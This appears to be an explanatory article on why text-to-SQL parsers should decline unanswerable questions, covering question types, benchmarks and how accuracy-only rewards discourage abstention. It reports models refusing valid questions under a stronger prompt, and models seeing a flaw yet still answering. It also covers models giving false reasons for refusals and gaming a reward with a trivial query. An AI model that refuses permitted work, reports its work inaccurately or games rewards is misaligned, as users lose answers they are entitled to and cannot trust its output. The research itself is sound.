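# Unanswerable questions in semantic parsing: why a system must be able to decline, and how to train it to

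## From a question to a database query

Semantic parsing translates ordinary language into a formal expression that a machine can run. When the input is a question about a database, that expression is a query. The most common form is text-to-SQL, where the query is written in SQL, the standard query language of relational databases. Companies, hospitals and public bodies keep much of their information in such databases, and many of the people who need it cannot write SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) cites industry figures that about two thirds of the global workforce have access to business intelligence tools, while 21% feel confident working with data. A parser lets people who lack that confidence type a question and read an answer.

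A question is unanswerable if no query over the given database returns the correct answer. A parser should then decline, which means returning no query and no answer. Most parsers return a query anyway, and the user gets a number or a list that looks like any other answer. They do this because of how developers train and score them.

### Tables, schema and SQL

A relational database stores information in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an orchestra or a show, and each column holds one property of it. The following invented concert database has two tables.

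Table **orchestra**

| orchestra_id | name | conductor | year_founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Riverside Philharmonic | Anna Moreau | 1921 |
| 2 | Northern Symphony | Peter Lind | 1958 |
| 3 | Harbour Chamber Orchestra | Ines Duarte | 1987 |

Table **show**

| show_id | orchestra_id | year | attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2024 | 1450 |
| 2 | 1 | 2025 | 1720 |
| 3 | 2 | 2024 | 980 |
| 4 | 2 | 2025 | 1302 |
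| 5 | 3 | 2025 | 1180 |

The schema is the list of tables, their columns and the links between them. Here it has two tables with four columns each and one link, from the orchestra_id in a row of **show** to the orchestra that played. The rows are not part of the schema. A parser normally receives the schema as text along with the question, sometimes with a short description of each column or a few sample values, so it relies heavily on the column names to identify what each column contains.

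Take the question "How many people attended shows by the Northern Symphony?" A correct query is:

```
SELECT SUM(show.attendance)
FROM show
JOIN orchestra ON show.orchestra_id = orchestra.orchestra_id
WHERE orchestra.name = 'Northern Symphony';
```

JOIN pairs each show with its orchestra, WHERE keeps only the rows for the Northern Symphony, and SUM adds up their attendance. The result is 2282. To produce this query, the parser has to match "attended" to the attendance column and read "how many people" as a sum. With COUNT in place of SUM, the query would count shows and return 2. Without the WHERE line, it would add up the attendance for all five shows and return 6632. Both of these queries are valid SQL, so the database would run them without an error.

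### How developers train a parser and score it

The raw material is a collection of pairs, each a question with a query that an annotator wrote for it. Two collections dominate the field. Spider has 10,181 questions over 200 databases, and BIRD has 12,751 pairs over 95 larger and messier ones. Dave and colleagues write the task as a formula:

Q̂ = argmax over Q of Pr(Q | q, S)

Here q is the question, S is the schema, and Q̂ is the query to which the model assigns the highest probability given both. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make the annotator's query more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several queries for the same question, a program runs them, and the model receives a reward for each one that returns the right result. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and put instructions and a few example pairs in the prompt.

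To score a finished parser, researchers first compared its query with the reference query word for word. That test fails many correct queries, because SQL offers several ways of writing the same thing. The usual measure now is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the predicted query returns the same result as the reference query:

EX = (number of questions where result of Q̂ = result of Q) / (number of questions)

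Execution accuracy can count a wrong query as correct, since two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. In the concert database, "How many shows took place in 2025?" has the answer 3. A query that counts orchestras also returns 3 and would be marked correct. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found 688 pairs of different questions in Spider's development set whose reference queries return identical results on the database that comes with the benchmark. When they ran the queries on several copies of each database filled with different data, 0.44% of those pairs still agreed. Execution accuracy can also count a correct prediction as a mistake if the annotator's query is wrong.

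### Why a query always comes out

Every question in these collections has a query. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Did You Ask a Good Question?*, pointed out that most text-to-SQL work assumed every input was answerable and generated SQL for it. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, criticized Spider and BIRD for the same assumption and added that such benchmarks give developers no incentive to build systems that abstain.

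A few unanswerable questions do get into the training data. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, report on a project in which SQL experts checked about 2,500 training examples from BIRD by hand. In 1.5% of them, the database could not answer the question. One asked how many products had been discontinued, but the database had no column for it. BIRD pairs every question with a query, so even these questions had one, and a model trained on the original data learns to write queries for unanswerable questions. The experts dropped these examples, which is sensible if the aim is accurate SQL, but the cleaned data then contain no unanswerable questions and so no examples of declining one.

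The same project also rewrote questions whose correct result was empty, because a model can earn full reward on those with a trivial query such as `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, which returns nothing on any database. An empty result still means that no row fits the conditions, which is an answer, so it would be a poor substitute for a refusal. But it is the closest thing to "none" that SQL offers, and no question in this training set has it as the correct result.

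The output side has the same gap, because the maximum in the formula above runs over queries only. Some query always has the highest probability, even if every candidate is wrong and the model gives each a tiny probability. A language model could in principle explain in English that a column is missing, so the restriction comes from the training, the prompt and the software around the model. For example, in *HybridResearcher* (2026), which includes an evaluation on part of the Spider 2.0 benchmark, the software rejects any final submission without an SQL query and requests the query again, up to two times. This rule is reasonable for a benchmark of answerable questions, but in a product it would override a justified refusal. According to Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, systems that generate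 several candidates and pick one also generally commit to a best choice even if all the candidates are incorrect.

Then there is the score. Under execution accuracy a refusal returns no result, matches nothing and counts as zero, exactly like a wrong query. The usual reward in reinforcement learning works the same way, with 1 for a matching result and 0 for everything else. Zhu and Choi describe a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, that turns these rewards into a training signal. It takes a group of attempts at one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation:

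signal = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which four are right, eleven are wrong and one is a refusal. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a signal of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The refusal gets −0.58 as well. Training pushes the model away from declining just as hard as it pushes it away from a bad query, and a bad query at least has some chance of matching by luck. (That scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing in general has a short proof, which belongs with the pricing of errors and refusals.)

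### A wrong answer that looks right

TrustSQL, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones. One of its databases, taken over from Spider, is about orchestras and has four tables with 23 columns in all. Its **show** table has an attendance column and nothing on the size of the halls. One test question was "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?" The system produced

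```
SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show
```

and the database returned 1326.4. (The invented table above gives the same figure, because its attendance numbers add up to 6632 over five shows.)

Attendance is how many people came to a show, which normally can't exceed the hall's capacity, so 1326.4 is at best a lower bound on the average capacity. The true value could be 1,400 or 4,000, and no query over this database can determine which. Someone who used the figure to decide how many tickets to print would be using the wrong quantity. The system used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, to screen the question before the parser wrote a query and to check the query for errors afterwards, and both passed.

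The user could not easily have noticed the error. The query is valid SQL over a column that exists, and it returns a single number, as the question required, of a believable size for a concert hall. As Liu and colleagues write, "nothing in the result of a wrong query marks it as wrong". Alrashed and colleagues call such queries "silent failures" and warn that explanations written by a language model can make matters worse, since people come to rely on the flawed output. The error is visible only in the SQL, where "attendance capacity" has become "attendance". Someone who reads SQL and knows the schema might notice this, but people with that knowledge have less need of a parser.

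A crash is a much milder failure. Had the parser written `avg(attendance_capacity)`, the database would have returned an error, because there is no such column. The user would have got no number, but would have known something was wrong. Many systems, however, feed the error back to the model and ask for a new query. Zhu and Choi list several leading systems that work like this. This helps when the question is answerable and the query only misspells a column name. For the capacity question, the easiest repair is to replace the missing column with the closest existing one, which is attendance. The new query then runs, and the user loses the only sign that the information was missing.

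### Two kinds of harm

Lee and colleagues distinguish two undesirable outcomes. A system can return a wrong query for an answerable question, as when it omits the WHERE line and reports 6632 people for the Northern Symphony. It can also return a query for an unanswerable question, as in the hall capacities example. In both cases, the user sees a number with no sign that anything is wrong.

They call for different remedies. A correct query exists for the Northern Symphony question, and a better parser will find it more often. Declining to answer would spare the user a false figure, but it would also withhold an answer the database can provide. No correct query exists for the hall capacity question, so refusing is the only correct response, however good the parser becomes at writing SQL. A missing column is one of several reasons a question can be unanswerable.

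A benchmark can detect the first harm by comparing the system's results with those of a reference query. An unanswerable question has no reference query, so execution accuracy is undefined and someone has to label the question itself.

### How accurate text-to-SQL is now

Systems now do well on answerable questions. The best published result on BIRD's test set was 81.67% when Dave and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2026. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top leaderboard score was just below 70% in 2024, and puts general-purpose frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s. The paper's own model, trained on the hand-checked examples described above, reached 93.0% on a version of BIRD's small development set in which experts had corrected the reference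 queries. The usual human score for comparison is 92.96%, which data engineers and database students achieved according to BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The comparison is approximate because they were scored on the original test set.

Spider 2.0 is a harder benchmark built from company databases, many with more than 1,000 columns. Its Snow version has 547 questions, and XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page lists a score of 23.58% for an agent that used OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. By May 2026 the leading entry had reached 96.70%, according to a snapshot in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026). These scores do not always carry over to other data. Three systems that get 63% to 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored only 27% to 37% on that paper's new enterprise benchmark. The reference answers are also unreliable.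 Dave and colleagues cite expert audits that found annotation errors in more than half of the examples examined from BIRD's small development set and from Spider 2.0-Snow.

All these figures come from systems that answer everything, tested on questions that are answerable except for a few that annotators let through by mistake. An execution accuracy of 82% therefore means that 18 questions in 100 are scored as failures, with no distinction between a wrong result and no result.

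The figures don't measure what happens when users ask for something the database lacks. Suppose that ten of every 100 questions are unanswerable, and that the parser gets 93% of the other 90 right and never declines. The system then answers about 84 questions correctly and six incorrectly, and it also returns answers to the ten unanswerable ones. Raising the parser's accuracy on answerable questions to 100% would correct the six wrong answers, but the system would still return answers to the ten unanswerable questions.

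## Deciding which questions cannot be answered

Whether a parser can answer a question depends on both the question and the database. In the concert database, "Who conducts the Northern Symphony?" is answerable because the **orchestra** table has a conductor column, and a query returns Peter Lind. If someone deletes that column, the same question becomes unanswerable. An annotator's label therefore holds only for the database the annotator used when assigning it.

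Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, express this as a function:

f(q, D, K) = the set of queries that correctly answer q

A question q is answerable if it has exactly one correct query, given the database D and any written knowledge K that comes with it, such as a glossary or a company policy. It is unanswerable if it has no correct query, and ambiguous if it has two or more different ones. Two queries count as different if their results would differ on some possible contents of the database.

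A glossary, like a column, can change whether a question is answerable. "Which shows were a success?" has no single correct query on the concert database because the database doesn't define success. If a glossary defines a success as a show with at least 1,300 visitors, the question is answerable, and three shows qualify.

Some labels also stay correct longer than others. *Failures in Natural Language Systems* (Mays, 1980) separates failures caused by a database's structure from those caused by its current contents. The structure may stay the same for months or years, while the contents can change by the hour. A label based on a missing column therefore stays correct for a long time, but one based on a missing row may be wrong the next day.

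### Six types

Some input has nothing to do with the database. A user might type "Thanks, that was quick!" or ask for an opinion on Mahler. Zhang and colleagues suggest replying with a short tutorial, since these users probably don't know what a database is for.

The hall capacity question cannot be answered because the database lacks the necessary column, and the same is true of "How many musicians does the Riverside Philharmonic have?" Links between tables can also be missing. Without the orchestra_id column in **show**, the database would still list every orchestra and every show, but no query could match each show to its orchestra.

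Other questions need knowledge from outside the database. "Why do audiences prefer large orchestras?" requires an understanding of causes, and "Which of these conductors have won a Grammy?" requires a list of prizewinners. This type is hard to distinguish from questions about a missing column, since the owner of the database could add a column for prizes.

Sometimes the database contains the relevant data, but SQL cannot produce what the user wants. "How many people will come to our shows in 2027?" requires a forecast, and "Draw me a chart of attendance" requires a picture.

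Conditions can also contradict each other. No row can satisfy "Which show took place in both 2024 and 2025?", because each show has one year. Annotators need to distinguish this from "Which orchestras played in both 2024 and 2025?", which is consistent and has an answer, the Riverside Philharmonic and the Northern Symphony. A parser that translates the second question as `WHERE year = 2024 AND year = 2025` introduces a contradiction and returns nothing.

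Finally, a question can be ambiguous. "Which orchestra draws the smallest audience?" has two reasonable readings. The answer is the Harbour Chamber Orchestra if the question means total attendance (1180), but the Northern Symphony if it means average attendance per show (1141).

### How three benchmarks divide the ground

The TriageSQL dataset (Zhang and colleagues) has four categories of unanswerable question, TrustSQL (Lee and colleagues) has five, and *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has nine. The table below sorts these categories into the six types.

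| Type | TriageSQL, Zhang and colleagues | TrustSQL, Lee and colleagues | PremiseSQL, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated input | Improper | no category | no category |
| Missing column or link | ExtKnow | column-surface, column-related, column-unrelated | question–schema contradiction, missing schema premise |
| Knowledge outside the database | ExtKnow | ext-know | external knowledge required |
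| Task SQL cannot perform | Non-SQL | non-sql | inexpressible in SQL |
| Contradictory conditions | no category | no category | internal text contradiction |
| Ambiguity | Ambiguous | left out | ambiguity, unclear intent, missing constraint, semantic gap |

The labels for unanswerable questions can mislead. "ExtKnow" is short for external knowledge, yet one TriageSQL example is "Which nation is Danilo Di Luca from?", asked of a table that no longer has its nation column. Lee and colleagues would treat that as a missing column. They split missing columns by how closely they resemble what is in the database. Their examples are "attendance capacity", which resembles an existing column name; the number of members, which would fit naturally into the orchestra table; and "What aircraft does Charles Dutoit own?", which uses a column from an unrelated database. PremiseSQL's two categories for missing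 columns differ only in whether the researchers altered the question or withheld part of the schema, which no user would see.

"Semantic gap" is the hardest category to place. Lin and colleagues use it where related columns exist but no rule connects them to an abstract concept, as in a question about a user's "impactful reviews". A definition of "impactful" would make this question answerable, so it is close to an ambiguous question. Another of their examples asks for a patient's "serious allergies", but the database has no severity column, so the information itself seems to be missing.

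### Is an ambiguous question unanswerable?

The benchmarks differ most on ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues count it as unanswerable, and it makes up 500 of the 2,000 unanswerable questions in their test set. In PremiseSQL, the four categories in the last row of the table account for 800 of 1,800 flawed questions. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) uses a cancer research database, and half of its 80 unanswerable questions are ambiguous. Lee and colleagues leave ambiguity out of TrustSQL because resolving it takes a conversation with the user. A system that never detects ambiguity could therefore miss a large part of the other three collections without losing points on TrustSQL.

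An ambiguous question can be labelled unanswerable or given its own label, and there is a case for each. If a system must reply once and cannot ask the user anything, it cannot know which query the user wants, so declining is the safe reply. But an ambiguous question does have a correct query, which the user can identify with a word, whereas no clarification will help a system find a concert hall's capacity if the database doesn't store it. Sullutrone and colleagues make this distinction. They class "List the students in my department" as ambiguous because it has one valid query for each department, and the user knows which department is meant. Separate labels seem better because they are easy to merge later, whereas splitting a merged label requires rereading every question.

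Ambiguity, like a missing column, depends on the database. *ARCS* (2026) describes it as arising where ordinary language meets a specific schema. For example, a request for students' "emails" is ambiguous only when the table has both a personal and an institutional address.

A workable rule is to label a question ambiguous only if its readings lead to answers that differ in a way the user would care about. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) uses a broader definition. It treats "show average score" as ambiguous when the reference query rounds to two decimals, and has further categories for duplicates, empty fields and tied ranks. By that standard, a large share of ordinary questions would be ambiguous.

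### What an empty result means

Three more questions about the concert database all return the same empty result in SQL, but for different reasons. The correct answer to "Which shows drew more than 2,000 people?" is none. For "Which shows took place in 2019?", there probably were some, since two of the orchestras are more than sixty years old, but the table starts in 2024. "Which shows did the Lakeside Orchestra play?" refers to an orchestra that is not in the table.

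Researchers disagree on how to label a question that mentions a value that appears to be missing from the data. Saxer and colleagues count "List all genes overexpressed in Martian cancer tissues" as unanswerable, because the tissue column exists but contains no such value. *AmbiSQL* (2025) treats a value that matches nothing in the database as a case of ambiguity. Lin and colleagues count "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" as valid and mark a refusal as an error, even though the sample rows they gave the models did not include Roma. Their choice is sound for a parser that sees only a few rows, since the city may be further down the table. Saxer and colleagues add that a missing column can be detected from the schema, but detecting a missing value requires looking it up in the data.

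An empty result is usually taken to mean that nothing of the kind exists. This reading depends on the closed-world assumption. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) formally defined this assumption, under which anything that cannot be proved from the database counts as false. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one concludes that flight 103 does not fly that route. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown.

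Reiter's example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and a table of who teaches whom, in which a and b teach student B. Under the open-world assumption, the query "Who does not teach B?" returns no names, because no entry states that c or d does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns c and d. Storing every negative fact would avoid the problem, but there are usually far too many to store.

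SQL queries make the closed-world assumption, which can mislead even when a query returns rows. In the concert database, a query for orchestras that did not play in 2024 returns the Harbour Chamber Orchestra. That answer is correct only if the table lists every show that year. Reiter noted that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. Most business databases meet this condition only for some tables and periods.

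A system can apply the assumption piece by piece. *Abductive Equivalential Translation and its application to Natural Language Database Interfacing* (Rayner, 1993) describes CLARE, a system built at the research institute SRI that could attach conditions to its translations. When a user asked for all payments made during 1990, CLARE could produce a query only by assuming that the user meant payments from SRI, and it displayed that assumption. The project report, *CLARE*, lists the possible replies to a yes/no question as yes, no, don't know, and a yes or no that depends on a stated assumption, for example that the events fell within the period the records cover. That assumption is false for the 2019 question, so the reply should be "don't know".

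### Questions that assume something false

The Lakeside Orchestra question needs a different remedy. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (Kaplan, 1978) gives an imaginary exchange with a typical query system of the period. A user asks which students failed the course CIS500 in spring 1977 and gets "Nil". The user then asks whether anyone failed it ("No"), how many passed ("Zero"), and whether the course was given ("No"). Each reply is correct, but the first three leave the user believing that the course took place.

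Kaplan starts from what a speaker must believe for a question to make sense. A presupposition is a statement that follows from every direct answer to the question. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes weekly lessons, because any day given as the answer implies that he does. A presumption need only follow from all but one of the direct answers. "Which students failed CIS500?" presumes that the course took place, which follows from every answer except "none". Someone who knew that the course had not taken place would already know the answer and have no reason to ask.

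Kaplan's system, CO-OP, detected false presumptions without any knowledge of universities. It turned a question into a graph in which each node was a set the user mentioned and each edge a relation between two sets. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" has four nodes: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. The user presumes that every connected part of this graph has members, for instance that there are Linguistics courses. The graph has nine such parts apart from the whole. CO-OP ran the full query first, and if the result was empty, it ran the parts as separate queries and reported the smallest one that returned nothing. If there were no Linguistics courses, CO-OP replied "I don't know of any linguistics courses" instead of "None". A question with a non-empty result took no extra time.

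The same check separates two questions about the concert database. "Which shows did the Lakeside Orchestra play in 2024?" fails at its smallest part because no orchestra has that name, and the system should tell the user this. "Which shows did the Harbour Chamber Orchestra play in 2024?" also has an empty result, but the orchestra exists, it has played shows, and there were shows in 2024. Only the combination is empty, so "none" is a proper answer if the records for 2024 are complete. CO-OP used only the database and a lexicon, so it could not check whether the records were complete, but its wording, "I don't know of any", is true whether or not they are.

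In later work on general question answering, *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) similarly argues that "There is no stock symbol for Mars candy" is a more informative reply than "unanswerable". But annotators cannot always agree on what a question assumes. *CREPE* (2022) calls this inherently debatable and relies on the most upvoted comment in an online community to settle it. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking these assumptions poorly makes general question answering worse.

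### When another column comes close

A database can hold the information needed to answer a question without having a column for it. The concert database has no column for an orchestra's age, but a query can subtract year_founded from the current year. Lin and colleagues include the question "What is the most common first name?" for a table that holds only full names. One of the models they tested wrongly declined to answer it, since SQL can cut each name at the first space.

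A proxy is different because it measures something else. For the "serious allergies" question, one model searched the allergy descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe", and another counted all allergies as the closest interpretation. Neither number is what the user asked for. Similarly, attendance is only a proxy for hall capacity.

A question is answerable from a column only if something other than the parser's guess connects the two. The connection may follow from the meaning of the words, as with age and year of founding, or from a written rule. Mays notes that a system cannot average grades that run from A to F unless its designer has assigned a number to each letter. The average is a correct answer under such a rule, but without one the annotator should label the question unanswerable, even if the proxy would be useful to mention in the refusal.

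### The objection from convention

One might object that answerability is only a convention, since a glossary entry or a rule for grades can change the label. The benchmarks partly support this objection. Zhang and colleagues define their Non-SQL category by "common SQL grammar", meaning the operators that mainstream text-to-SQL systems handled in 2020, so some of those questions became answerable when parsers improved. Lee and colleagues drew their non-sql questions from a list of 27 tasks that includes anomaly detection, visualization and web search, all of which an agent with a programming language and a browser can do. They also left out questions like "Find me patients born after WWII", where the database lacks one fact that any language model can supply.

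Even the forecast question is harder to classify than it looks. Total attendance in the concert database is 2430 for 2024 and 4202 for 2025, and SQL can project the same increase forward to get 5974 for 2026. This answers a question about next year only if the users accept the method. They probably shouldn't here, since two thirds of the increase comes from the Harbour Chamber Orchestra, which has no show on record for 2024.

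The objection rules out a label that holds for every system, but a question can still have a definite label for a particular system. The function f already takes the written knowledge K as an input, and it can take the permitted tools as another. An organisation that deploys a parser can then fix all the inputs in a labelling guide, which should cover the schema version, the glossary, the period each table covers, the tools, and the treatment of ambiguity. Annotators must review the labels whenever one of these changes, and a score on one benchmark predicts little about a system with a different guide.

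### Labelling one question

With such a guide at hand, an annotator can label a question as follows.

1. Check that the input asks for information of the kind the database holds. If not, label it unrelated.
2. Write down each reasonable reading. Discard any whose conditions cannot hold together, and if none is left, label the question contradictory.
3. For each remaining reading, list the facts it needs and find the column, link or written rule that supplies each one. A proxy does not count. If every reading lacks something, label the question unanswerable and note what is missing.
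4. Check that the permitted tools can compute the result. If they cannot do so for any reading, label the question as beyond the system's tools.
5. Count the readings that are left. If there are two or more and their answers differ in a way that matters to the user, label the question ambiguous.
6. If one is left, write the query and run it. Check that the records cover the whole period and group in question, even if the result is not empty. If they don't, label the question unanswerable.
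7. If the result is empty, test each part of the question separately, as CO-OP did. If a part fails because the user assumed something false, label the question as a false presupposition and write down the correction. Otherwise the question is answerable, and the answer is "none".

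## What language models do by default and when told to check

An annotator who follows the steps above checks the question before writing a query. Language models mostly skip this check unless they are told to do it. When they are told to, they also decline many questions that have an answer. The PremiseSQL experiment measured both tendencies in 16 models.

Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite questions from Spider and BIRD so that each contained one flaw. A second model and then human reviewers rejected most of the 15,192 candidates, and the researchers kept 200 in each of eight categories. For the ninth, "missing schema premise", they left 200 questions unchanged and withheld part of the schema instead. This gave 1,800 flawed questions, each paired with its original.

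Every model received all 3,600 questions under three prompts. The ordinary prompt contained the schema, the question and an instruction to generate SQL. The second added a warning: "The question may contain errors. You must assess its validity before answering." The third stated that the question "is logically flawed and contains incorrect premises", which was false for the original questions. Under all three, the model could decline by leaving the query empty and giving a reason.

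| Average over 16 models | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions: flaw detected | 0.319 | 0.672 | 0.931 |
| Flawed questions: model declined | 0.177 | 0.635 | 0.936 |
| Originals: query written | 0.988 | 0.903 | 0.523 |
| Originals: correct result | 0.713 | 0.652 | 0.399 |

A partial refusal counts half in the second row. The last row covers the 1,726 original questions whose reference query ran reliably. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the replies to flawed questions, and their scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 2,160 replies.

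With the ordinary prompt, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49.2% of the flaws. Models also detected more flaws than they acted on, so a user who sees only the query result may miss the warning. When asked for "all the titles" in a database where songs and albums both have titles, Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the ambiguity but then returned both columns merged into one list. When asked which episode had both won and lost the same award, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained that this was impossible but wrote a query to search for it anyway.

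The gap between detecting a flawed question and declining it nearly disappeared under the warning, which also required the model to fill in a field stating whether the question was valid. Under the two stronger prompts, models that marked a flawed question invalid declined completely in 94% of cases, and those that marked it valid almost always wrote a query. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from misjudging whether a question was valid.

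### Why the originals matter

Under the assertion, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, detected 96.8% of the flaws and declined almost every flawed question. But it wrote queries for only 0.4% of the original questions, or about seven out of 1,800. A program that refused every question would have done about as well on the flawed questions and hardly worse on the originals.

One original question was how many tweets had been posted on Wednesday, and the table had a weekday column. Qwen3.5-397B declined because the schema did not show whether the days were stored as full names or abbreviations. Other models were less affected by the false assertion. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 92.3% of the flaws under the same prompt and still wrote queries for 94.1% of the original questions.

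No one would deploy the assertion, since it is false for most questions, but it is useful for testing whether a model judges the question or merely follows the prompt. The warning is the realistic option, but it also lowered the share of originals with a correct result, from 0.713 to 0.652. Accuracy among the queries that models wrote stayed at 0.722. The originals they declined were thus about as likely to have produced correct results as the rest, so the warning did not filter out the weaker queries.

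Suppose again that ten of every 100 questions are flawed. At the average rates, the ordinary prompt produces queries for about eight of the ten and correct answers to 64 of the other 90. With the warning, these figures drop to about four and 59. The warning also prevents about two wrong answers to sound questions. In total, it prevents about seven wrong answers and loses between five and six correct ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

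The originals are not perfect controls. Xu, Lin and Ma found in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) that as many as one in ten of BIRD's development questions leave open a choice that changes the answer, so some refusals that PremiseSQL counts as errors may be justified. This could explain part of the drop under the warning, but it can hardly explain a model that refuses nearly everything.

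### Which flaws models notice

The averages hide large differences between types of flaw. With the warning, the 16 models scored as follows.

| PremiseSQL category | Flaw detected | Model declined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal text contradiction | 0.972 | 0.920 |
| Question–schema contradiction | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| Inexpressible in SQL | 0.900 | 0.853 |
| External knowledge required | 0.861 | 0.830 |
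| Semantic gap | 0.757 | 0.710 |
| Missing constraint | 0.611 | 0.537 |
| Missing schema premise | 0.586 | 0.568 |
| Ambiguity | 0.242 | 0.210 |
| Unclear intent | 0.193 | 0.202 |

Models detect contradictions easily but struggle to detect ambiguity. Average detection is 0.67 across all categories, but it is 0.45 for the four closest to ambiguity (semantic gap, missing constraint, ambiguity and unclear intent) and 0.85 for the rest. A team that handles ambiguity separately can therefore expect a warning to work better than the overall average suggests.

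Detection rates differed widely between two categories that both involve missing columns or links. When the researchers rewrote a question to ask for something the schema lacked, such as an actor's email address, the detection rate was 0.923. When they kept an ordinary question and removed part of the schema that it needed, the rate was 0.586. A likely reason is that an ordinary question still fits most of the remaining schema, which makes a substitute easy to find. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because the second group did not go through the same review and some of its questions may still be answerable in another way.

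Sullutrone and colleagues found a similar weakness in eight open-weight models. Among their unanswerable questions, the hardest to explain correctly were those where both tables existed but nothing linked them. The explanations improved sharply when the researchers gave the models each question's category, so the difficulty was detecting the missing link.

### The assumption nobody asked for

To find out how models turn flawed questions into queries, Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures. In 72.6% of them, the model had added an assumption that neither the question nor the schema supported, such as a threshold, a proxy or a choice of column. For example, when asked how many tweets were likely to appear next Wednesday, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick counted the tweets from past Wednesdays, which assumes that the future count will equal the historical total.

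Stronger prompts changed the kind of failure. Added assumptions fell from 81% of failures under the ordinary prompt to 31% under the assertion, while misuse of the supplied context rose from 1.5% to 58%. In those misuse cases, the model mistook a few sample rows for the whole table or denied that a column existed when it did. So even a model that rejects a flawed question may give the user a false reason.

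When a question is ambiguous, the step models usually miss is reporting the assumption they made. Xu and colleagues wrote 204 sets of three requests that differed in a single choice. One request left the choice open, and the other two each specified a different reading. For example, "average rental price per day" can mean the average of the films' daily prices or the average price divided by the average rental period. If two films cost $6 each, one for two days and the other for six, the first reading gives $2.00 and the second $1.50.

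The prompt asked the models to state any important assumption and to supply SQL for other supported readings. Among the sets where a model could compute both readings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. When a model left out a reading, it could compute that reading on request in 72% to 94% of sets, depending on the model. Sampling a model several times seldom produced the missing reading.

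Models did worst on choices that the request did not mention. For example, if several rows tie for first place, a query can return one of them or all of them. No model gave both versions in more than one of the 22 sets about ties.

### Whether better models solve the problem

With PremiseSQL's ordinary prompt, newer models detect more of the flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detects 0.261 of them, GPT-5.6-Luna 0.312, GPT-6-Luna 0.386 and GPT-6.1-Sol 0.417. Claude Opus went from 0.281 in version 4.6 to 0.492 in version 5.5. These are large gains for models that all date from 2026, and later ones may well do better.

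The gains shrink when the prompt includes a warning. GPT-6.1-Sol detects 71.7% of the flaws and GPT-5.4 detects 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the assertion, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead.

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it detects unanswerable questions. The three Qwen3.5 models have 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With the ordinary prompt, their detection rates are 0.399, 0.351 and 0.315 respectively. The smallest does best, both with this prompt and with the warning. Sullutrone and colleagues had models with 7 to 122 billion parameters sort questions into answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable, and the models were right 42% to just over 70% of the time. The smallest model came last, but on the questions built from BIRD, a model with 24 billion parameters matched one with 120 billion.

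### What reasoning training does

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes them worse at noticing missing information. The study tested 20 models on 20 datasets of general questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the user has not mentioned it. The researchers could compare two reasoning models with the ordinary versions they were trained from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where such training raises accuracy.

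Raising the reasoning limit of one of these models from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) improved its accuracy but not its abstention, and abstention got worse on one set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention.

The researchers suspect that the training reward discourages abstention. They also tested a model at successive stages of its training, and abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits the calculation in the first section, where a refusal earns the same negative signal as a wrong query. Failure to notice the problem seems a less likely cause, because the written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning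 models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction.

AbstentionBench has weaknesses of its own. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) audited its labels and judged several of them hard to defend, especially in large subsets. Its models are also old by now. Newer experiments on other questions partly confirm the result:

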